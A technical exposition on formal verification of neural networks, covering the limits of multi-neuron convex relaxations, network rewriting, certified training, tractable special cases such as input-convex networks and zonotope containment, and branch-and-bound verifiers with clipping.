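The strongest relaxation of this type treats all the neurons of a layer jointly and uses the convex hull of the layer's graph, the smallest convex set that contains every input-output pair the layer can produce. It is exact for any network with one hidden layer, because the network's output is a linear function on the graph, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set as on its convex hull. No polynomial-time algorithm can compute this relaxation unless P = NP, since maximizing the output of the cut network from the previous section is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

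Even this relaxation fails on networks with two hidden layers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network, with four more ReLUs, computes

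f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If one of them is 0, the other can be as large as 2. The reachable pairs (u₁, u₂) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend it along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2).

Within the triangle, f = 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On an arm, one of the two absolute values is 1, so f is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore m = 1, which f attains at points such as (1, 0).

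The point (1, 1) would give f = 0. No input produces it, but it lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), which the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce. Any convex set that contains all the reachable pairs therefore also contains (1, 1). A layer-by-layer relaxation passes only such a set to the next layer, and later constraints must hold for every point in it, so they cannot exclude (1, 1). The relaxation's lower bound is thus at most 0, so it cannot prove f > 0 even though f is never below 1.

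Multiplying the last layer by T raises the network's minimum to T but leaves the relaxation's bound at 0 or below. Mao and colleagues state this as a theorem: for every number T and every convex input region with flat faces that is larger than a single point, there is a ReLU network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives a bound that is off by at least T.

Since rescaling alone can make an additive error large, they also prove a version relative to the true range. The first layer outputs u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(1 − x), which map the interval [−1, 1] to a bent path in the plane. The convex hull of this path is a thin triangle. The function u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1) is 0 on the path but positive inside the triangle, and the remaining layers approximate a large multiple of it. The true output then varies by at most 1, while the relaxation's output interval can be arbitrarily long.

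A relaxation could also link neurons in different layers, and so use information that is lost in the convex hull of a single layer. A relaxation that spans the whole network is exact, but as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note, producing it is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues show that for every fraction below 1 and every T, there is a network on which a relaxation spanning that fraction of the layers at a time is wrong by at least T.

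Their construction separates the two halves of a network like the one above with layers that pass their input on unchanged. With enough of these, no group of layers that the relaxation handles together reaches from one half to the other. If weighted sums and ReLUs count as separate layers, the example has five, and a relaxation that handles 90% of the layers at a time fails once 55 layers are added. A verifier could delete the added layers before it starts, but the theorem concerns relaxations that take the network as given. Mao and colleagues have formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

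Multi-neuron constraints still help in practice, although they take longer to compute. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds them only for a small set of neurons that look likely to cause loose bounds. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems on digit classifiers than before, with 17% less running time.

### Rewriting the network or dividing the region

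The failures above depend on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Mao and colleagues show that for any network and region, there is another network with the same outputs on that region for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. They pass the original output y through two more ReLUs:

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M).

Every real output lies between m and M, so this leaves it unchanged. For any y, including values that only the relaxation allows, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and M − m. The relaxation includes this constraint because it covers both neurons jointly, so its bounds become exactly m and M. In the example, the new output is 1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2).

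Mao and colleagues describe this as something no single-neuron relaxation can achieve, citing the theorem about max(x, y). But that theorem demands exact bounds on every box, whereas their rewriting works for one chosen region. For a single region, even IBP becomes exact if the two ReLUs are nested:

M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(y − m)).

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one receives at most M − m and returns a value between 0 and M − m. IBP's output interval is therefore [m, M], however loose its interval for y was. For max(x, y) on the unit square, this gives the exact range [0, 1]. On the smaller square where both inputs range from 0 to ½, IBP's bounds for the same rewritten network are loose again, because cutting the output off at 1 has no effect there.

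These rewritings do not contradict the hardness results, because they contain m and M, the numbers that the verifier is supposed to find. Guessing a lower cut-off above m would change the network's outputs, and checking that a cut-off is low enough is itself a verification problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a suitable rewriting in general, because running IBP on the rewritten network, which also takes polynomial time, would give the exact minimum and maximum of the original.

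The same is true of networks with nearly exact IBP bounds on every box. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the approximation theorem from ReLU to most other common activation functions, but the networks they construct grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They also proved that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even if the starting point is a network that is already robust. An efficient construction would make it easy to estimate the range of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and they show that this is hard for every error below ½. (The limit is ½, not the 1 that applies to certified bounds, because an estimate may err on either side. Always answering ½ is then never wrong by more than ½.)

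Dividing the input region also restores exactness, without changing the network. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any convex piece whose image stays convex after each weighted sum. If every piece meets this condition, the lowest bound over the pieces is the true minimum.

In the example, four pieces are enough, one for each combination of signs of the two inputs to the first layer's ReLUs. One piece maps to the triangle, two to the arms and one to the point (0, 0). The lower bounds on the pieces are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the overall bound is exactly 1. The point (1, 1) no longer loosens the bound because no single piece produces both (2, 0) and (0, 2).

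For a network that finds the largest of d inputs by comparing them one after another, a verifier that uses the triangle relaxation and splits until every neuron is stable produces 2^(d−1) pieces, or about 537 million for 30 inputs. A multi-neuron relaxation needs no splitting on this network, and Mao and colleagues show that it never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation in the worst case. But it takes longer on each piece, so it is not always faster overall.

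### Networks trained to be verifiable

A developer who controls the training can avoid much of this looseness by choosing weights that suit the verifier. In certified training, for every training image, the program computes lower bounds on the margins between the correct class and each other class, and adjusts the weights to raise these bounds. IBP's formulas are simple enough for this, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that they can be used directly as a penalty in gradient-based training.

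The last row of the table of robust errors shows the effect. On a network trained with Wong and Kolter's fast method, that method proves that the robust error is at most 18.32%, while the true value is 14.45%. On a network of the same size trained on adversarial examples, the same method at the same ε proves only that the robust error is at most 71.34%, although the true value is at most 34.37%.

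Training can tighten IBP's bounds by changing the signs of the weights. IBP is loose when the network relies on terms that cancel. If no weight is negative, every neuron rises or stays level as any input grows, so all the neurons are lowest at the same corner of the box and highest at the opposite one, and IBP is exact. But such a network can only compute functions that never decrease in any input, which is far too restrictive for recognising images. Training therefore has to balance tight bounds against the range of functions the network can compute. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier result that good IBP bounds require strong restrictions on the signs of the weights.

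Training for verifiability can reduce accuracy, especially at large radii. Salman and colleagues trained the same small digit classifier this way at several values of ε. The version trained at ε = 0.1 misclassified 4.09% of unaltered test images, and the version trained at ε = 0.3 misclassified 39.22%. The second classifier was inaccurate even though its bound was tight, since the best triangle program gave an upper bound of 60.17% on its robust error, very close to the true 59.85%.

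Although IBP is looser, training with it usually gives better results than training with tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. Baader and colleagues cite a study by Jovanović and others that traces its advantage to the optimisation: a training objective based on IBP changes continuously with the weights and is suitably sensitive to them, while objectives based on tighter relaxations lack at least one of these properties. Developers therefore often use different methods for training and verification. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), they train with IBP and then verify the finished network with tighter bounds inside branch and bound.

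The impossibility theorems still hold for networks produced by certified training. A network trained with IBP on the three points still has a radius below 1 at which IBP fails, and any network for max(x, y) still has a square on which the triangle relaxation is loose. Training can only make such failures less frequent on the inputs and radii that matter to the user. Baader and colleagues suspect that tighter relaxations would allow more accurate networks if the optimisation problems could be solved. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations but leave developing a practical method to future work.

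## Restricted cases in which tightness can be guaranteed

The hardness theorems cover the class of all ReLU networks, so they don't rule out tightness guarantees for smaller classes. Such guarantees exist, but each has a tradeoff, and they often exclude the kind of network that people most want to verify.

### Few inputs

One way to find the exact minimum is to go through all of the network's linear regions. In their work on zonotope containment, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the regions layer by layer:

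1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between its two pieces along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs. With n neurons and d inputs, these hyperplanes cut the input space into at most about n^d cells.
2. Inside one cell, every first-layer neuron is a linear function of the input. The neurons of the next layer therefore also switch along hyperplanes there, and they cut the cell into at most about n^d smaller ones.
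3. After the last hidden layer, f is linear on each cell. A linear program finds its lowest value on the part of the cell that lies in the input region, and the smallest of these values is m.

For ℓ layers this takes n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the length of the network's description. If d and ℓ are fixed, that is polynomial time with a gap of 0. But the exponent grows quickly with d and ℓ. For the aircraft networks mentioned earlier, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the expression is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is only an upper limit, and the actual number of regions can be far smaller.

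Froese and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis implies that finding a multicoloured clique with k colours in a graph with v vertices takes time v raised to a power that grows in proportion to k. Their clique network, described earlier, has one input per colour, so d = k, and its size is polynomial in v. An algorithm that could compute the maximum of every network with one hidden layer in N^√d steps, where N is the length of the network's description, would therefore find these cliques in time v raised to a multiple of √k, which the hypothesis rules out.

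The exponent must therefore grow in proportion to d, though Froese and colleagues leave open whether it could be smaller by a constant factor, as in n^(d/2). Requiring sparse or small weights would not help, because each neuron in the clique network already has only a few nonzero weights, none of them very large.

Accepting an approximate answer would not help much either. The clique network's maximum is at least 1 lower when the clique is missing, so the same argument applies to any verifier that guarantees an additive error below 1. Froese and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every multiplicative ratio.

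Verification is also NP-hard for arbitrarily deep networks, even with a single input, as Froese and colleagues prove. In their construction, the input represents a k-digit whole number in base n. Each of the first k hidden layers splits off one digit, and the remaining layers check whether the variables named by the digits satisfy a logical formula. Again under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also rule out any general algorithm whose exponent grows only like the sum ℓ + d rather than the product.

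### Searching a grid

If the network's output cannot change too steeply, a verifier can ignore the linear regions and evaluate the network on a grid. Let the input region be the unit cube, and let K be an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm, so that changing every input by at most t changes the output by at most Kt. The verifier cuts the cube into small cubes of side s and computes f at the centre of each. No point in a small cube is further than s/2 from its centre, so

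L = (lowest value at a centre) − Ks/2

is a valid lower bound. The lowest value at a centre is also an attack value, so m cannot exceed it, and the gap m − L is at most Ks/2. For an additive error of η, the verifier can set s = 2η/K, which requires (K/2η)^d evaluations, rounding K/2η up to a whole number.

The table compares this with region enumeration for layers of 100 neurons. The grid column assumes K = 10 and η = 0.1, which means 50 points along each side.

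| Inputs | Regions, one hidden layer | Regions, two hidden layers | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10² | 10⁴ | 50 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 2,500 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 10¹⁷ |

The exponent in the grid's point count does not depend on depth, so a grid can be the better choice for a deep network with few inputs and a small K. But the grid gives only an additive error η, and halving η multiplies the number of points by 2^d. Multiplying the last layer by 1,000 also multiplies K by 1,000, so keeping the same η then takes 1,000^d times as many points.

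The verifier also needs a value for K. The formula for the width of IBP's output interval gives a valid one, |W_ℓ|⋯|W₂||W₁|·1, but it can be much too high. For the 20-layer, two-input network where IBP's radius was 1,024 times too large, the formula gives K = 1,024, although the true constant is 1, so the grid would need about a million times as many points as necessary.

No fast method can reliably avoid such overestimates. Froese and colleagues show that approximating the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. An overestimate leaves the grid's bound valid and only increases the running time.

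A grid would also need too many points for the single-input networks from the hardness proof. Their input ranges over about n^k whole numbers, and the output can be positive near only one of them, so the grid needs at least one point for each number.

### Input-convex networks

Another restriction is to input-convex networks, in which no weight after the first layer is negative, though the first layer's weights and all the biases can have either sign. ReLU is convex and never decreases, and sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, so the output is a convex function of the input. This means that between any two inputs, the function's graph never rises above the straight line joining its values at those inputs.

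The minimum of such a network is easy to compute because every local minimum of a convex function is global. The triangle program finds this minimum. Let x be the input in any solution the program allows. In the first hidden layer, the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ y keep every h at or above the neuron's real output at x. Later weights are nonnegative, so overestimates in one layer can only raise the values in the next. The program's output is therefore never below f(x), so L = m however many neurons are unstable.

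Maximizing an input-convex network over a box is hard. The cut network is input-convex if all the edge weights are positive, so Håstad's limit of 17/16 on the guaranteed ratio still applies. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box or an ℓ₁ ball at a corner. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, but an ℓ₁ ball has only 2d, each of which changes a single coordinate by ε. Evaluating the network at those 2d corners therefore gives the exact maximum over the ℓ₁ ball.

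Whether a user needs the network's minimum or maximum depends on the property. If an input-convex network computes a score that must stay above a threshold, verification is easy because it needs only the minimum. The aircraft requirement sets an upper limit on a score, so verifying it would require the maximum. Input convexity helps less for classifiers with several classes, because a margin is the difference between two convex scores and is generally not convex.

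The Lipschitz constants of input-convex networks are also easier to compute, at least in some norms. In the ℓ₁ norm, the constant is the steepest slope in any single coordinate. In the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest sum of absolute slopes across all coordinates. Froese and colleagues use an earlier result by Hertrich and Loho, which implies that linear constraints of polynomial total length can describe the convex hull of the network's gradients. For a network with d inputs, the ℓ₁ constant then takes 2d linear programs, which find the largest and smallest slope in each coordinate, while the ℓ∞ constant takes 2^d, one for each combination of signs. With 20 inputs, that is 40 programs for ℓ₁ and about a million for ℓ∞.

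The Euclidean norm is harder. Froese and colleagues cite work from August 2026 that rules out, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any exact algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than d, even with one hidden layer. The same work gives an algorithm for one hidden layer that comes within any chosen percentage of the true constant. Its running time grows exponentially with d, but only as a fixed-degree polynomial in the size of the network.

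### One hidden layer without biases

Some guarantees allow negative weights if the network has a single hidden layer and no biases. Such a network computes

φ(x) = Σ λᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x).

We can multiply each wᵢ by |λᵢ|, which leaves only output weights of 1 and −1. Collecting the positive and negative terms gives φ = φ₊ − φ₋, where φ₊ and φ₋ are convex and nonnegative.

Each part corresponds to a zonotope, a shape formed by adding line segments. Let Z₊ be the set of all sums Σ tᵢwᵢ over the neurons in φ₊, with every tᵢ between 0 and 1. For a given x, the largest value of z·x over all z in Z₊ is φ₊(x), reached by setting tᵢ = 1 where wᵢ·x is positive and tᵢ = 0 elsewhere. Z₋ corresponds to φ₋ in the same way.

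If Z₊ lies inside Z₋, then φ₊ ≤ φ₋ everywhere and φ is never positive. Conversely, if some point of Z₊ lies outside Z₋, a hyperplane separates that point from Z₋, and a vector x perpendicular to the hyperplane gives φ₊(x) > φ₋(x). This verification question is therefore the same as asking whether one zonotope contains another, as Froese and colleagues point out in their work on injectivity.

The approximation algorithms estimate the smallest factor r by which Z₋ must be stretched to contain Z₊. This is simplest when the neurons come in pairs with opposite weights, as in the cut network, because both zonotopes are then symmetric about the origin. Then r is the largest value of φ₊(x)/φ₋(x), and φ is never positive if and only if r ≤ 1.

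Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, analysed a linear program that Sadraddini and Tedrake proposed for this problem. The program writes each segment of the inner zonotope as a weighted sum of segments of the outer one. It adds up the absolute weights on each outer segment and minimises the largest total. This minimum is never below r, so a value of at most 1 proves containment. If the zonotopes have different centres, adding one segment to the inner zonotope reduces the problem to the symmetric case.

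The three-vertex graph with weights 1, −2 and −2 has

φ₊ = |x₁ − x₂| and φ₋ = 2|x₁ − x₃| + 2|x₂ − x₃|.

The inner zonotope has one segment, in the direction x₁ − x₂, and

x₁ − x₂ = ½·2(x₁ − x₃) − ½·2(x₂ − x₃).

Each outer segment has a total of ½, so the program returns ½. This proves that φ is never positive, and since φ is 0 at the origin, M = 0. The triangle program gives only the bound M ≤ 1.

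Kulmburg and colleagues proved that the program's value is at most √p times r, where p is the number of inner segments. A pair of neurons with opposite weights counts as one segment, so the program is exact on this graph. With 100 inner segments, a value of at most 1 proves that φ is never positive, and a value above 10 proves that it is positive somewhere. If the value is between these thresholds, φ may or may not be positive somewhere. The program is also exact if the outer zonotope has exactly d segments pointing in independent directions, and they report that it is often exact in other cases too. They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio unless NP = RP, where RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve.

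*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer method whose ratio depends on the number of inputs d and not on the number of segments. The ratio is O(√(d/log d)), or at most a constant times √(d/log d). The method looks for a point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one. In each round it draws a random direction and uses it to pick a point of the inner zonotope. It then shortens the segments that align most strongly with that direction and changes coordinates before the next round. A linear program can check whether each picked point lies in the outer zonotope.

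If the inner zonotope extends beyond the outer one by more than the stated ratio, a single run finds a point outside the outer zonotope with probability at least a constant divided by d·log⁴d. Repeated runs make a miss unlikely. If they find nothing, the method reports that the outer zonotope, stretched by the ratio, contains the inner one. To prove that φ is never positive, a user would therefore have to stretch the inner zonotope by the ratio before running the method.

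The method reports a false inclusion with probability up to δ, so it is not sound in the sense used here. The user chooses δ, and lowering it from 1% to one in a million only triples the number of runs. A point outside the outer zonotope, however, proves that φ is positive somewhere.

Eisenbrand and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a ratio that grows more slowly if its only information about the outer body comes from testing whether polynomially many points belong to it. An algorithm that uses the outer zonotope's segments directly might do better, but they know of none that does.

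### A ratio of two parts is not an error in their difference

These guarantees limit the error in the ratio φ₊/φ₋, whereas the network outputs the difference φ₊ − φ₋. They are therefore consistent with the result that no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee any approximation ratio for a network's maximum.

Suppose a method proves that φ₊ ≤ Rφ₋ for some R ≥ 1. Then φ ≤ (R − 1)φ₋, so if the maximum of φ₋ on the region is 1,000, the upper bound on φ is 1,000(R − 1). Now suppose the true r is 1, so that φ is never positive and M = 0 on any region that contains the origin. A method with a ratio of 1.01, far better than anything available in general, could return R = 1.01 and a bound of 10. A method with a ratio of 10 could return a bound of 9,000. Since M = 0, neither bound is within a finite factor of M.

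The hardness proof uses this kind of cancellation. Suppose a graph has only one positive cut, not counting its mirror image, and the cut's positive edge weights sum to 1,000 and its negative ones to −999. The cut's weight is then 1, and r = 1000/999. To distinguish this graph from one with r = 1, a method would need a ratio below about 1.001.

The guarantee is still useful when φ₋ is sufficiently larger than φ₊. If φ₋ is at least α times φ₊ at every input, a sound method with ratio α proves that φ is never positive. The guarantee does not cover networks that rely on a close balance between their positive and negative terms.

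Much better ratios are possible without subtraction. Semidefinite relaxations, which replace products of variables with the entries of a constrained matrix, have guaranteed ratios for some one-hidden-layer problems. For the maximum of Σ|gᵢ·x| over a Euclidean ball, the relaxation described by Kulmburg and colleagues gives a bound that is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the true maximum.

### An early result for smooth activations

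Researchers have sought tightness guarantees that hold before the verifier runs since at least 2018, when Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues published *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. Their main method computes valid bounds for networks of any depth, but it doesn't limit the gap between those bounds and the true values. They also proved two tightness results for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid, on a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x₀.

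The first result gives the exact maximum if ε is small enough. The algorithm computes the gradient of the output at x₀ and moves a distance ε from x₀ in that direction. It then repeatedly computes the gradient at the latest point and moves a distance ε from x₀ in the new direction. In a small ball the gradient's direction barely changes, so the points converge to the global maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues prove this for radii below ν/(2Λ), where ν depends on the weights and on the activation's slopes at x₀, and Λ bounds how fast the gradient can change. At half that radius, their upper bound on the distance to the maximum falls to a third of its previous value with each step.

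For larger balls, they replace the network with its quadratic approximation at x₀. Semidefinite programming can maximise a quadratic function over a ball exactly, even when the function is not concave. If the activation's third derivative is bounded, the result differs from the network's true maximum by at most κε³, where

κ = (1/6) Σ ηᵢ|cᵢ|‖wᵢ‖³.

Here wᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i, cᵢ is its output weight, and ηᵢ is the largest absolute value of its activation's third derivative. Adding κε³ to the result therefore gives a certified upper bound with a gap of at most 2κε³.

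For example, take 100 tanh neurons with weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of 1 or −1. The third derivative of tanh is at most 2 in absolute value, so κ is about 33. At ε = 0.1 the gap is at most 0.07, while the output could change by as much as 10 from its value at x₀. At ε = 1 the bound on the gap is 67, which is of little use because the output can change by at most 100.

Dvijotham and colleagues say that their assumptions are strong and that their results do not immediately apply to most practical situations. The results do not apply to ReLU networks at all, because the proofs require activation functions whose slope changes gradually, and the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1.

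## Branch and bound: valid bounds at any stopping time

A verifier can tighten a loose bound on any ReLU network, even one outside the special classes with tightness guarantees, by dividing the instance into smaller cases and bounding each one. Branch and bound repeats this step for as long as the user allows, and it has a valid lower bound whenever it stops. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best-performing tools in the 2026 competition combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

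### The algorithm

A part is a subset of the input region that the verifier treats as a separate case. For each part P, the verifier stores a number L(P) that the output provably never falls below on P. To prove f > 0, it proceeds as follows:

1. It bounds f on the whole region, which is the first part, and runs an attack.
2. It discards every part whose bound is above 0, because the property holds there. The remaining parts are open.
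3. It chooses an open part and splits it in two. One way is to pick an unstable neuron with input y and require y ≥ 0 in one half and y ≤ 0 in the other, so that this ReLU is linear in each half. Another is to cut the range of one input coordinate.
4. It bounds f on both halves, looks for lower outputs there, and returns to step 2.

The verifier returns "verified" if no part remains open, "falsified" if it finds an output of 0 or less, and "unknown" if time runs out first.

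Let L_t be the smallest bound among the open parts after t splits, and let A_t be the lowest output found so far. Then L_t ≤ m ≤ A_t for every t. Each split replaces a part with two halves that cover it, so the open and discarded parts always cover the whole region. One of them therefore contains a point where f = m. If that part is open, its bound is at most m, and L_t is no higher than that bound. If the verifier has discarded it, then m > 0, and every open part has a bound of at most 0, so L_t ≤ 0 < m. The second inequality holds because A_t is an output the network produces.

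When no part is open, the smallest bound among the discarded parts replaces L_t. To report a number after a successful proof, a program must therefore track this minimum as it discards parts.

A_t never rises if the program keeps its best input. L_t can fall, however, because some methods give a looser bound on a smaller region. For ReLU(x) on [−1, 0.9], CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0 and returns the exact minimum, 0. After a split at the midpoint, CROWN uses a slope of 1 on the right half, [−0.05, 0.9], and the bound drops to −0.05.

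To prevent this, the program can store each part's bound and give each half the higher of its own bound and its parent's. The parent's bound is valid for each half because the half lies inside the parent. Then no split can lower L_t. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the bounding method is never looser on a smaller region, but the example shows that this is false for CROWN.

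A split on a neuron's sign also adds a condition such as y ≤ 0, which plain backward substitution cannot use. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and others published in 2021, solved this problem, and current GPU methods derive from it. On the half where y ≤ 0, the term βy is never positive for any β ≥ 0, so f ≥ f + βy. The verifier bounds f + βy from below by backward substitution, and every choice of β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound on f for that half. On the half where y ≥ 0, it uses f − βy.

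Each split neuron has its own β, which the verifier improves by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with the slopes. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many parts at once. The tool α,β-CROWN optimizes both the slopes and the β values, and it won the competition in 2025 and 2026.

### One split on the running example

The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1 − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

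outputs 0 everywhere, but its best bound from the triangle program is −½. A split on the sign of x makes every ReLU linear on each half. The terms then cancel exactly, so the bound is 0 on both halves, and L_t rises from −½ to the true minimum in one split. If we add 0.001 to the output, the bound rises from −0.499 to 0.001, which proves f > 0.

Cutting the input interval at its midpoint works equally well here, but only because the midpoint is 0. On [−1, 2], where f is also 0 everywhere, the first cut is at 0.5. The triangle program's gap on an interval from l to u that contains 0 is u|l|/(u + |l|), so it starts at 2/3, then falls to 1/3 on [−1, 0.5] and 1/6 on [−0.25, 0.5]. Each cut halves the gap, but 0 always lies a third of the way from one end of the interval that contains it, so no cut lands on 0 and the gap never closes. With 0.001 added to the output, the proof takes ten cuts at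 midpoints, whereas splitting on the sign of x takes one.

### Guarantees before and after the run

Suppose k neurons are unstable on the whole region. Each sign split permanently settles one of them, so each part results from at most k splits, and the run ends with at most 2^k final parts. If every neuron is settled on a part, f is linear there, and a linear program either finds the exact minimum or shows that the part is empty. Branch and bound with sign splits is therefore complete. Zhang and colleagues give the same argument for the standard algorithm, on which they build their verifier.

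This guarantee has little practical value if k is large. Zhou and colleagues give an example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, and 2^800 has 241 digits.

Cuts on input coordinates have no such limit. The gap on each part shrinks as the part does, so the run ends if m is above 0. It also ends if m is below 0, provided that the verifier evaluates f at the centre of every part. But if m is exactly 0, the run may never end. For example, the function |x − ⅓| on [0, 1] violates f > 0 only at x = ⅓. Repeated halving never reaches that point, and the part that contains it cannot have a bound above 0.

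After a run, the measured gap A_t − L_t is an upper limit on the true gap m − L_t. If a run times out with L_t = −0.04 and A_t = 0.01, the verifier returns "unknown", but the user knows m to within 0.05. Unlike the limit of 2^k parts, this guarantee covers only one instance and is available only after the run.

The general hardness results also apply to branch and bound with a time limit polynomial in the length of the input. If P ≠ NP, no error bound can then be guaranteed in advance for every network, and on some network that outputs exactly 1 everywhere in the region, the run ends with L_t ≤ 0. Every input gives A_t = 1, so the measured gap is at least 1. This gap is still a valid bound on the error, but it is too large to be useful.

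### Stopping at a threshold

The verifier stops refining a part as soon as that part's bound is above 0, so a "verified" answer can leave m uncertain. If we add 1 to the running example, m is 1, but the triangle program's first bound is ½, so the verifier stops immediately.

To find m itself, the verifier can discard a part only when that part's lower bound is at least A_t. The discarded parts then contain no output below A_t, so the smaller of A_t and the lowest bound among the open parts is a valid lower bound L_t on m. When no parts remain open, L_t = A_t = m.

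A timeout can also leave a useful bound. The aircraft requirement limits a score to 1500. If the verifier runs out of time after proving that the score never exceeds 1503, an engineer may find that acceptable. For a classifier, a margin bound of −0.4 is less useful because it does not rule out a change of decision. But if the verifier used input cuts, it has still proved that the decision stays the same on each box it discarded.

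Only some tools report these numbers. General-purpose mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi, which some verifiers use for smaller networks, routinely report the best bound, the best solution and the gap between them. Luna, the bound propagator by LeCates and Wu, outputs numerical bounds but does not branch. Oliva, the verifier by Zhang and colleagues, returns only "true", "false" or "timeout", although it stores a bound for every part it has examined. The competition requires only an answer and, if the property is false, a violating input, so its results do not show how close a tool came to a proof before timing out.

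Dvijotham and colleagues used the term "anytime" for bounds of this kind in 2018, but their method does not branch. It attaches a multiplier to each equation of the network. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound on the largest violation, so the user can stop searching for better ones at any time. But for ReLU networks this bound cannot get past the convex relaxation barrier that Salman and colleagues described, whereas branch and bound can continue until it reaches the true value.

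### What decides how fast the bound improves

Progress depends on how many parts the verifier can bound per second and on how much each split raises the bounds. There is often a tradeoff between the two. In the example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing the intervals of all hidden neurons can take 10 seconds per part. Keeping the old linear bounds and evaluating them on the part's smaller input box takes only 0.3 seconds.

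Zhou and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify reuses bounds that the verifier has already computed. Backward substitution produces an inequality f(x) ≥ a·x + c for each part. Even if the minimum of a·x + c is negative, the property holds wherever a·x + c is positive, so the verifier needs to examine only the rest of the part. Relaxed clipping shrinks the part to the smallest box that contains this remaining region, using a simple formula to compute the new limits for each coordinate.

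The running example with 0.3 added to its output shows how this can replace a split. The triangle program's bound on [−1, 1] is −0.2, which is too low for a proof. The ReLU's lower line with slope 1 gives the bound x/2 − 0.2, which is positive for x > 0.4. The line with slope 0 gives −x/2 − 0.2, which is positive for x < −0.4. Only [−0.4, 0.4] is left, and the triangle program's bound there is 0.1, which completes the proof.

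However, 0.1 is not a certified lower bound for the whole interval, because just outside [−0.4, 0.4] the verifier has shown only that the output is above 0. Clipping at 0 therefore speeds up the yes-or-no answer but gives less information about m.

Complete clipping uses the inequality a·x + c ≤ 0 directly when it recomputes the intervals of selected hidden neurons. As in β-CROWN, it adds a non-negative multiple of a·x + c to the quantity being bounded. It finds the best multiple exactly by sorting the input coordinates when there is one inequality, and optimises one multiple at a time when there are several. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with Gurobi, which they limited to ten steps per linear program. Gurobi's bounds were about as accurate but took roughly 880 times as long to compute.

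They tested both versions on three benchmarks with few enough inputs for cuts on coordinates to work well. In the table, complete clipping includes relaxed clipping.

| Benchmark | Parts without clipping | Parts, relaxed | Parts, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
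| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

The number of parts is a poor measure of speed by itself. On the controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of parts by 96% compared with no clipping, but it saved little time overall because it processed about 63,000 parts per second, compared with 675,000 for relaxed clipping. On the computer systems, it needed only slightly fewer parts than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long.

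Complete clipping had a clearer advantage on harder problems. One task was to prove that a neural network keeps a simulated drone stable over a large range of starting states. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping needed 58 hours and 2.6 billion parts, while complete clipping needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion parts. With an even larger range of starting states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

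Zhou and colleagues also tested image classifiers, for which they split on neurons. On 200 instances from a benchmark with 100 classes of small photographs, β-CROWN proved 119 properties. It proved 126 with clipping, and 131 with both clipping and constraints learned from earlier branches. At most 168 of the properties can be true, so up to 37 true ones remained unproved.

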